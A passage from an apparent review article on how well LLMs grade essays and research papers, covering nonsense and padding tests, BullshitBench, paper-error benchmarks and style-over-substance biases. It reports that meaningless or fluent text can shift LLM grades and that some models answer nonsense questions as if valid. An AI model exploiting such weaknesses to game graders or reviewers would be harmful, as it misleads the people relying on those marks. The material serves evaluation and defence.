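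Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. This result is more worrying for grading, and poetic licence doesn't explain it, because meaningless words give an argument no extra support.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at the University of Cambridge who took no part in the research, said the effect could short-circuit a model's judgement. He wasn't convinced that people are very different, since almost any form of reasoning has blind spots. But he warned that processes with little human oversight could be exploited, such as journals' use of LLMs to review submissions.

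After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT began to label some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, a good result on published examples may be weak evidence of how well a model would handle new ones.

### A scoring system that resisted padding

The most favourable evidence comes from Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. Both work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test they studied, and helped build the scoring system. The test describes situations, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project, and asks students what they would do or advise. It measures skills like collaboration and problem-solving, so spelling and style aren't supposed to count.

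Acuity's system marks each answer in two stages. First, an LLM from the GPT-5 family checks the answer for particular features, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression then combines the results into a mark from 1 to 5, using weights that people can inspect. The company developed the system with 26,571 answers marked by trained people. E-rater also combines features with a regression, but its features describe the writing, whereas Acuity's describe what the student proposes to do.

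Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers of varying quality, with an average length of 54 words. They altered the answers in several ways and had the system mark them again. They measured the effect of each alteration with Cohen's *d*, which is roughly the change in the average mark divided by the standard deviation of the marks.

| Change to the answers | Average mark | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
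| Added a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Repeated the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Altered 30% of the characters at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Altered 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Altered 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
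| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without earning extra marks. Repeating the whole answer lowered the mark, though it had raised scores by 0.93 on a 6-point scale in an earlier study of an older type of scoring system. Sophisticated wording made little difference. When another LLM rewrote the answers at reading levels from about third grade to the first year of college, the average mark stayed between 2.89 and 3.22.

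The padding that Walsh and Ivan call meaningless restates the scenario clearly and accurately but adds nothing, whereas BABEL's sentences are nonsense. The results show that the system doesn't reward length for its own sake, but not how it would score a learned-sounding paragraph that has no meaning.

The off-topic results are closer to a test of nonsense, since a good answer to one question can be meaningless as an answer to another. Marks fell sharply when answers were paired with a new question that tested a different skill, but only 35% of these answers got the lowest mark, compared with 4% when paired with their original questions. When the new question tested the same skill, only 13% got the lowest mark, and the answers kept about two-thirds of the marks they had originally earned above the minimum.

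The two-stage design helps explain the difference. For two questions about collaboration, the LLM checks for the same features of collaboration, though the regression may weight them differently. An answer that shows those features can therefore earn marks even if it addresses the wrong situation. Some of that credit may be fair, because general advice about working in a group can apply to more than one scenario, but a history essay about the wrong war would deserve it less.

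The findings cover one system and one test, which schools mainly use for low-stakes feedback. Walsh and Ivan warn that systems built on less capable models may not do as well. They recommend flagging unusual answers separately, even when a system usually gives them low marks.

### Models that answer meaningless questions

BullshitBench tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. Its creator, Peter Gostev, works at Arena, a platform where users compare models. The project page, *BullshitBench v2* (published as petergpt), lists 100 questions, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics.

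The questions combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. One example from the project, which Gostev gives in the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), asks how much of the variation in a software team's release frequency is explained by its indentation style, as opposed to the length of its variable names. A version of Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model began with a similar objection, but then called both habits strong indicators of engineering culture.

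Three LLM judges sort each reply into one of three categories:

- clear pushback, if it rejects the premise
- partial challenge, if it flags a problem but still works with the premise
- accepted nonsense, if it treats the question as valid

The table shows the percentage of replies with clear pushback. The figure for GPT-5.5 chat is from the project page's update of May 7, 2026, and the others are from Arena, which ran some models at several settings.

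| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78 |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 |

GPT-5.5 chat also partly challenged the nonsense in 39 cases and accepted it in 27. Newer models from OpenAI and Google did not always do better than their predecessors, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

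These percentages come from models answering questions, so they aren't success rates for grading nonsense essays. A grader may be more critical than a chatbot, because it is already asked to look for faults, while a chatbot has to hold back an answer that the user wants. But nonsense may be harder to spot in an essay. Each BullshitBench question is short and built around one bad premise, while an essay may mix a few empty paragraphs with several sound ones.

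The benchmark also scores how a model responds to nonsense, which is different from whether it notices it. Gostev found that GPT-5.4's reasoning often questioned the premise in a line or so, then spent many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. In an unsigned critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, ashitaorbis searched 3,242 replies in the "accepted nonsense" category for explicit signs of detection, such as "not a real concept". The search found them in 194 replies, or 6%, though this figure is rough because it relied on matching phrases. The critique accepts that Gostev's scoring is defensible, because a confident answer may mislead a user whatever the model noticed. Grading has the same problem when a grader identifies an error but barely lowers the mark.

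Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly rejected only 37% of the nonsense questions, yet it is one of the three judges, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Judging is easier than answering the questions, because the judges' instructions already treat the premise as nonsensical and the judges only have to decide whether the reply challenged it. Arena reports that they still agree only about 80% of the time.

### Screening checks for different kinds of nonsense

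A grader that rejects one kind of nonsense may pass another, so a school or exam board needs a separate check for each kind. The basic method, which Walsh and Ivan used, is to alter real answers and compare the marks before and after. It also helps to have the grader mark some unaltered answers twice, because the marks may vary by chance.

The more answers the check uses, the smaller the effect it can detect. Walsh and Ivan calculated that they needed at least 500 answers to estimate *d* with a 95% confidence interval less than 0.2 wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so 50 answers would give an interval about 0.6 wide. A check of that size could detect a fall like the 1.33 for off-topic answers, but not one like the 0.24 for repeated text.

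**Random strings** are the easiest nonsense to catch. Before the LLM sees an answer, ordinary software can check what share of its words appear in a dictionary, with a threshold low enough that weak spellers still pass. To test the grader itself, an evaluator can scramble more and more of the letters in real answers and see when the marks drop sharply. Acuity's system coped with answers that had 30% of their characters altered, which a person could barely read. That tolerance is useful in a test that ignores spelling, but half-scrambled answers still contain traces of the real ones, so the evaluator should also submit strings that were random from the start and check that they get the minimum mark.

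To create **off-topic text**, the evaluator can pair existing answers with the wrong questions. Some of those questions should come from the same topic as the answer, since those mismatches were harder for Acuity's system. The evaluator should check more than the average mark. In the easier of Acuity's two tests, the average fell by 1.42 points, but 65% of the mismatched answers still scored above the minimum. Before the check, a teacher should decide which mismatched answers deserve some credit.

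**Shuffling sentences** preserves an essay's vocabulary, facts and grammar but destroys its line of argument. None of the experiments above tried this on an LLM grader. The weakness was already known, since Kabra and colleagues mention an older scoring model whose developers trained it with well-written essays whose paragraphs had been shuffled. An evaluator can shuffle the sentences of several good essays and see whether the marks for organisation and reasoning fall. Marks for factual knowledge may reasonably stay the same, and a short answer that only lists facts may lose no marks at all. The test works best with essays that a human reader agrees are worse after shuffling.

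Nonsense that sounds learned is the hardest kind to test, because its style may earn marks even when its content deserves none. An evaluator can swap nouns between the sentences of a good essay, fixing the grammar where necessary. This scrambles the meaning but keeps the words, so a grader that gives both versions similar marks is probably responding to vocabulary and style. An evaluator can also write the same piece of nonsense in rare words and in plain ones. Neither version means anything, so the rare words shouldn't earn a higher mark.

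As well as testing the grader on whole essays of gibberish, the evaluator should replace a single paragraph of a reasonable essay with nonsense and see whether the grader's comments identify it. Cahill and colleagues expected partial nonsense to be harder to identify, and a student who is bluffing is more likely to write it. Asking the grader to summarise the argument is less reliable, since ChatGPT produced sensible paraphrases of BABEL's gibberish. The nonsense passages should be new, in case the model has already encountered the published examples.

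The check also needs difficult writing that makes sense, such as a page of real philosophy or a specialist's explanation of a technical method. ChatGPT compared one of Greene's BABEL passages to "philosophical or post-structural writing", which suggests that a model may confuse nonsense with difficult writing. A grader that gives low marks to everything dense would catch the nonsense, but it would also penalise students whose writing is difficult but correct.

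## Can graders find errors in research papers?

Graders find many of the errors in research papers, and more than they did in 2025. That year the best model found about a fifth of the errors in a collection of published papers whose authors had admitted the mistakes. In 2026 tests, the best models found 60–70% of planted errors, and a Google system built to check papers found 26 of 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers. The tests differ too much for these figures to measure progress exactly, and most of the newer ones don't count false alarms. Graders are much worse at judging whether research is important than at finding errors.

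### Why a paper is harder to check than a short answer

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 flawed papers. The papers average about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 18 images, and 76 of them contain a single known error. Nearly everything the grader reads is therefore sound, and it has to choose which of several hundred statements to check.

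Testing a statement can take specialist knowledge. One mathematics paper was withdrawn because a gap in the proofs of two theorems invalidated most of its results. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. An expert found that o3 had rejected a correct use of a known theorem in a setting rarely discussed online. Gemini's calculation was reasonable but relied on a false statement, much as a student might misremember a fact.

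Other checks depend on connecting distant passages. o3 wrongly reported a contradiction in a materials science paper that gave the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per litre) but used 0.2 M in its experiments. The range described the final mixture, while 0.2 M described the acid before mixing. The paper gave the range only once and never showed the calculation that links it to 0.2 M, though a chemist would probably have worked it out.

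### Errors that authors admitted

SPOT contains 91 errors from papers published in 2024 or later. Son and colleagues found them through withdrawal notices on the preprint server arXiv and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. In 59 cases the paper's authors issued a correction, and in 32 they retracted the paper. The largest groups are 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures.

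Each model received the text and images and had to list every error with its location. A flag counted as correct if it gave the right location and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the known error. The table shows average results over eight runs.

| Model | Known errors found (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0 | 3.0 |
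| GPT-4.1 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The best model missed 79% of the errors and produced about 15 wrong flags for every correct one. The count of wrong flags includes any real errors that the authors had not acknowledged. These probably make little difference to the count, since experts who checked the flags on a few papers found only one, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

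Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images and less than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. When Son and colleagues removed the figures, most models did better on the 48 errors that a reader could detect from the text alone, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse.

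Newer models have done much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, found 26 (90%).

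In PAT, one agent divides the paper into segments and gives the harder ones more computation. Other agents check one segment each, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports and uses web searches to remove invented papers and theorems. In one paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim in a single reading, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

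Jayaram and colleagues print these results beside o3's 21.1%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Their subset leaves out the duplicated images, none of which o3 found. Their scoring also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, though a person checked every decision. A fairer baseline is the 35% o3 scored, with figures included, on the 48 errors detectable from text, most of which were in equations or proofs. Against that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is still clear and PAT's is still very large.

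The SPOT test of PAT doesn't include a count of wrong flags. The nearest evidence comes from two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, where authors could run their drafts through earlier versions of PAT before submitting. Of the authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Google built the tool and ran the survey, and authors with a good experience may have been more willing to answer. Even so, a tool that finds a fatal error can be worth using if its other comments are quick to dismiss, and authors can usually dismiss them faster than outside reviewers, who don't know the work as well.

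### Errors planted in good papers

Collecting real errors is slow, so other researchers insert their own, as in the tests on short answers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with machine-learning papers that ICML accepted in 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 identify a paper's main claims and then alter the text so that one claim no longer held. A single error could require changes in several places to keep the paper consistent.

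They then removed the easy errors. An error was removed if the model that wrote it rated it too easy or found it when given the altered paper. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's passed this filter and some technical checks. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. People reviewed 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be valid.

Each of five models read the altered papers as PDFs and returned up to ten passages that might contain an error, with the most serious first. Xi and colleagues compared each passage with the known faulty text using a similarity score:

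*S* = 1 − *d*/max(|*x*|, |*y*|)

Here *d* is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other, and |*x*| and |*y*| are the passages' lengths in words. A passage counted as a hit if *S* was above 0.5 for any matching run of sentences, or if an LLM judged that the passage contained the error. The table shows the percentage of errors found among a model's first one, three and ten passages.

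| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

Part of GPT-5's lead comes from making more guesses. It typically returned nine passages, compared with four for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results are much closer when only the first three passages are counted. A reviewer who checked only one suggestion per paper would rarely find the planted error with any of these models.

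Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 21.5% of the planted errors in FLAWS, although it had chosen the correct short answer over one with a false detail 97% of the time. One reason for the gap is that papers are longer than short answers. Another is that FLAWS contains only errors that a strong model had already missed once, so miss rates are higher than they would be for a random sample of planted errors. However, the scoring can overstate how well models do, because a model can get credit for pointing to the right passage for the wrong reason.

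Newer models have scored higher on other planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3% and the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 14.7%.

GPT-5.5 reached 71.6% when run inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that goes through a paper one passage at a time. The program keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so the model can compare each passage with material from many pages earlier. The improvement was largest for errors in prose. The share of reasoning errors found rose from 37% to 68%, while detection of small changes to formulas improved less. This suggests that errors were hard to find partly because the relevant passages were far apart, since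 a flawed argument often spans more text than a wrong symbol.

The score also depends on how subtle the errors are. When Litvak first planted errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the models caught nearly all of them, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. In the final version, with 100 errors in 10 papers, GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, caught 57 and 30.

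Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about it. Graders also often overlooked a missing warning or condition in short answers. Omissions may be harder to notice in a paper, because the grader has to know what a complete paper would contain.

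Litvak did not check whether the systems' other comments were right, and checked only some of the planted errors by hand. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors. Some of the rest may describe real weaknesses in the original papers, but Litvak says that models often report errors that aren't real. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem when they put OpenAIReview online. Users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and most complaints were about false positives and trivial points.

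Some models a journal might use do worse than the strongest ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 planted or otherwise verified errors in manuscripts. On average, they found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that told them to verify the content. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and wrong p-values with the ordinary prompt, but neither model noticed any of the reversed trends. On average, the models detected fewer errors when they received the figures as well as the text, although Pixtral-Large did equally well either way when told to verify.

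### Retracted and fabricated papers

A grader might avoid some of this work if it could recall which papers had been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by giving three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asking whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B misclassified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for it.

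Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and got only 28 false claims of retraction when using titles and abstracts and 55 when using full texts. But a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" will have a low false-alarm rate even if it can't identify retracted articles.

These figures measure what the models remember about an article's history, not their ability to find its errors. An abstract may give no sign of why a journal retracted the paper, and some retractions involve misconduct that even the full text doesn't reveal. When a submission cites a retracted study, a grader may treat the study as good evidence. Checking online for a retraction notice is more reliable than depending on the model's memory.

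Even when a grader notices a problem, its verdict may not change. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that LLM reviewers sometimes raised concerns about the integrity of fabricated papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

### Can a grader tell whether a paper is right?

Lu, Luo and Yu are more favourable about correctness in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (October 2026). They conclude that LLM referees can usefully judge a finance paper's soundness and clarity, but not its importance.

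Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the main 2024 finance conferences. It scored each paper from 0 to 10 for correctness, clarity of writing, originality and significance, and from 0 to 100 overall. They averaged four reviews of each paper, then checked whether one of the top three finance journals had published it within two years. All of the publications came after GPT-4o's training data ended, and its output rarely included claims about what had happened to a paper.

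Of the 276 papers in the main analysis, 18 reached one of those journals. The researchers estimated the link between score and publication with a logistic regression:

Pr(published) = Λ(*α* × score + controls)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The controls include the paper's length and the authors' publication records. A positive *α* means that papers with higher scores were more likely to be published. The table gives *α* for each score, with its *z* value (*α* divided by its standard error) in brackets. A *z* value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

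| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69 (2.00) | 0.68 (2.31) |
| Exposition | 0.67 (2.68) | 0.49 (1.71) |
| Originality | −0.07 (−0.33) | −0.15 (−0.66) |
| Significance | −0.14 (−0.56) | 0.39 (1.33) |

GPT-4o's overall score also helped somewhat to predict publication. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.9-percentage-point higher chance of publication, from a base of 6.5%. Giving GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees, which stresses the importance of a paper's contribution, did not make its scores for originality or significance more useful. The results for 41 accounting papers were similar, but only five had reached a top journal.

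"Correctness" here is the model's opinion of whether the analysis, design and interpretation are convincing. Nobody checked the papers for errors, so the study can't give a miss rate. It found that papers GPT-4o rated as more convincing were more likely to reach a top journal. This doesn't conflict with SPOT or FLAWS, because a grader could miss most individual errors and still give slightly higher marks to sounder papers. GPT-4o's correctness scores varied little, with a mean of 8.4 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Publication is also an imperfect test of correctness, as the papers in SPOT show.

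The claim that models can't judge importance is uncertain, because estimates from 18 published papers are imprecise. For GPT-5's significance score, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, which includes a link as strong as the one for correctness. The papers had also passed a selection committee, so the least important work was probably missing from the sample. Lu and colleagues recommend having a model do the technical check and people judge the contribution. The error benchmarks support using a model for a first technical check, as long as nobody treats a clean report as proof that the paper is sound.

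### Judging which research is worth doing

Graders can judge merit more easily when papers differ widely in quality. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded machine-learning papers with weak ones, using citations, awards, conference decisions and review scores as signs of quality. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. But the papers came from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have learned about the more famous ones in training.

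Research proposals are a harder test because they have no results or reputation yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of AI safety proposals, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident.

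Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%. Guessing would average 50% but could easily give anything from 40% to 60% on only 92 pairs, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

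Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored close to chance at detecting errors in research papers.

These results concern merit rather than factual error, so a model that picks the less promising proposal hasn't necessarily overlooked a false statement. The researchers often disagreed about whether a technique would work. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used very little text to reason and could not search the web.

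## Why do fluent and confident texts earn high marks when the content is wrong?

Five explanations are common, and several may apply to the same essay. Form is easier to check than truth. Developers train models on human preferences, which partly reward style. One good quality can raise the scores for others. Many rubrics give most of their marks to form. Finally, a grader may treat confident wording as a sign of knowledge. The evidence for this last explanation is mixed. In the main experiment, confident phrases rarely helped false answers, but expressions of doubt often hurt correct ones. Studies of student essays also suggest that graders don't simply reward polish.

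### Form is easier to check than truth

A grader that does only the easier checks will give fluent text a high mark even when its content is false. A grader can spot a spelling mistake just by reading the text, but it has to know the right date to see that one is wrong, and it has to work through an argument to see that it fails.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how graders judge factual errors and poor language. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers had factual errors, while others had correct facts but poor spelling or grammar. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and the major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. GPT-4, Claude-1, 377 crowd workers and 20 better-qualified annotators, whom the study calls experts, then chose between pairs of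 answers.

The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two versions have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win this share of their contests, with a draw counting as half a win:

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

Every version started at 1000. The answers in the table were about 100 words long, except for the last one.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowd workers |
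|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 | 1074 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| Correct facts, poor spelling | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |
| Correct, but about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |

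GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors 90 Elo points above accurate answers with poor grammar, which means it would prefer the false answer about 63% of the time. Several minor factual errors lowered an answer's rating by 276 points, about as much as poor spelling did (269 points).

The difficulty of checking facts may explain why GPT-4 accepted an invented name, but it doesn't explain the coffee advice, which is obviously bad. Wu and Aji also read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one, even after identifying the errors. The prompt listed level of detail as well as accuracy among the things to judge, so GPT-4 was partly following instructions when it chose the longer answer.

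### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, then making the model more likely to produce answers like it. If those people rarely check facts, this training may favor style over truth, and the model may then grade by the same standard.

The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment seem to have checked few facts. Major factual errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points with them, and poor grammar lowered it by 76. GPT-4's penalties were about nine times larger but in almost the same proportion, at 621 and 711 points. The experts took off 270 points for major errors and only 54 for grammar. GPT-4's resemblance to the crowd is suggestive, but the crowd's ratings were close together, so chance could have produced much of the pattern. Wu and Aji also didn't examine how GPT-4 acquired its preferences.

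*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides more indirect evidence by comparing how several leaderboards ranked eight leading models. The rankings from an LLM grader correlated at 0.81 with votes by users of Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have known answers. This fits the idea that graders learn what people like. However, the users' votes correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two collections. The grader tracked correct answers less well than the voters did, so learning from human preferences may not be the whole cause.

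Feuer and colleagues also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini grade them again. Changing one important fact in each answer, such as "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Condensing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A user choosing a chatbot might also mind the sarcasm more than the factual error, but a history teacher should care more about the error. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the factual change affected only one claim.

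A direct test would have the same model grade the same essays before and after preference training. Neither study did that, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### One good quality lifts the scores for others

Because of what psychologists call the halo effect, a marker who likes an essay's prose may also score its reasoning generously without meaning to.

Wu and Aji found signs that grammar affects accuracy ratings when they had accuracy, helpfulness and language rated separately. GPT-4 gave answers with correct facts and poor grammar an accuracy rating of 1018, well below the 1200 for correct answers in good English and also below the 1120 for answers with one minor factual error. The experts put the three versions in the same order, so people may have the same weakness. Some of the difference may be fair, since bad grammar can make a claim unclear.

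Asking GPT-4 to judge accuracy separately still helped a lot. On accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical answers 224 points above those with major factual errors, but overall it had rated them 90 points below.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in newer models. The study gave 12 models essays in Portuguese and English, with scores for several traits of the writing. A good essay should score well on many traits, so a simple correlation between the scores proves little. Sunkavalli therefore calculated the score that each essay should get on each trait, given its overall quality, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the trait. The measure of halo is the average correlation between what remains:

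*H* = average of corr(*e*ⱼ, *e*ₖ) over all pairs of traits

Here *e*ⱼ is the actual score on trait *j* minus the expected one. *H* is about 0 when there is no halo.

On two sets of English school essays, the LLM graders had a median *H* of 0.19 and 0.37. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for people and models, had found a higher *H* for the models. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether models have a stronger halo effect than trained people, but there is no good evidence that they do.

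In a test of six cheaper models, scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halved the median effect, from 0.31 to 0.16. But the essays had no separate score for factual truth, so the study can't show how much good prose raises accuracy scores.

### Rubrics that give most of the marks to form

Sometimes the grader is following a rubric that gives most of its points to form. Suppose a 10-point rubric gives 3 points to accuracy and 7 to form, and a student submits a beautifully written essay with a false thesis. The essay earns 10 if the grader misses the error, and still earns 7 if the grader catches it and takes off all 3 accuracy points.

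If the grader catches such errors 40% of the time, the average mark is

0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8

The false thesis therefore lowers the student's mark by 1.2 points on average. Now suppose the school caps the mark at 4 whenever the grader finds the central claim false. The table shows the average mark for different rates at which the grader catches the false claim.

| Errors caught | Rubric alone | With the cap |
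|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The cap doubles the average penalty, because an essay with a caught error loses 6 points instead of 3, but it has no effect when the grader misses the error. At a catch rate of 40%, six in ten essays with the false thesis still get full marks and the rest get 4, so students who make the same error can end up 6 points apart. Doubling the catch rate without a cap would produce the same average of 7.6, but only two in ten essays would keep full marks.

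A cap also makes false alarms more harmful. A wrongly flagged essay worth 10 points would fall to 4 instead of 7. In a class with 20 essays that argue false theses and 180 sound ones, a grader with a 40% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would cap 8 essays correctly and about 4 wrongly. A teacher should therefore read every essay before applying the cap. A language exam may not need a cap, since the examiners may have intended to give 7 points for form.

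Capping the mark when the central claim is false is most useful with a grader that detects errors but barely lowers the mark, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the trigonometry answer. The grader can answer yes or no to whether the central claim is false, and ordinary software can then apply the cap, so the grader doesn't decide how many marks to deduct.

Rubrics can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o overlooked legal weaknesses in the Polish appeal-board exam, where style earned few marks. When a rubric sets no weights, a grader has to choose its own. Feuer and colleagues asked four LLM graders for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models graded, the overall verdict had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These figures suggest that style counted for a lot,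 although they aren't the graders' weights, because models with better style often gave more correct answers too.

Scoring content separately doesn't guarantee that a model judges it well either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model's average content score on one set of essays was only 0.18 points above the human average. But the model agreed much less closely with people on individual essays, with a weighted kappa of 0.391 (the weighting penalises large disagreements most).

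### Confident and hedged wording

A student who writes "It is beyond doubt that the treaty caused the war" may seem to know more than one who writes "The treaty may have caused the war". If graders mistake confidence for knowledge in this way, false answers should get higher marks when they are stated confidently.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this idea on trivia answers that people had already judged correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts. Five models then graded the answers with a reference answer in the prompt. The table shows what percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct and 156 wrong answers each grader accepted as correct.

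| Grader | Correct, confident | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, confident | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 93 | 74 | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 | 87 | 89 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78 | 83 | 77 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94 | 95 | 92 | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 95 | 48 | 38 | 53 | 13 |

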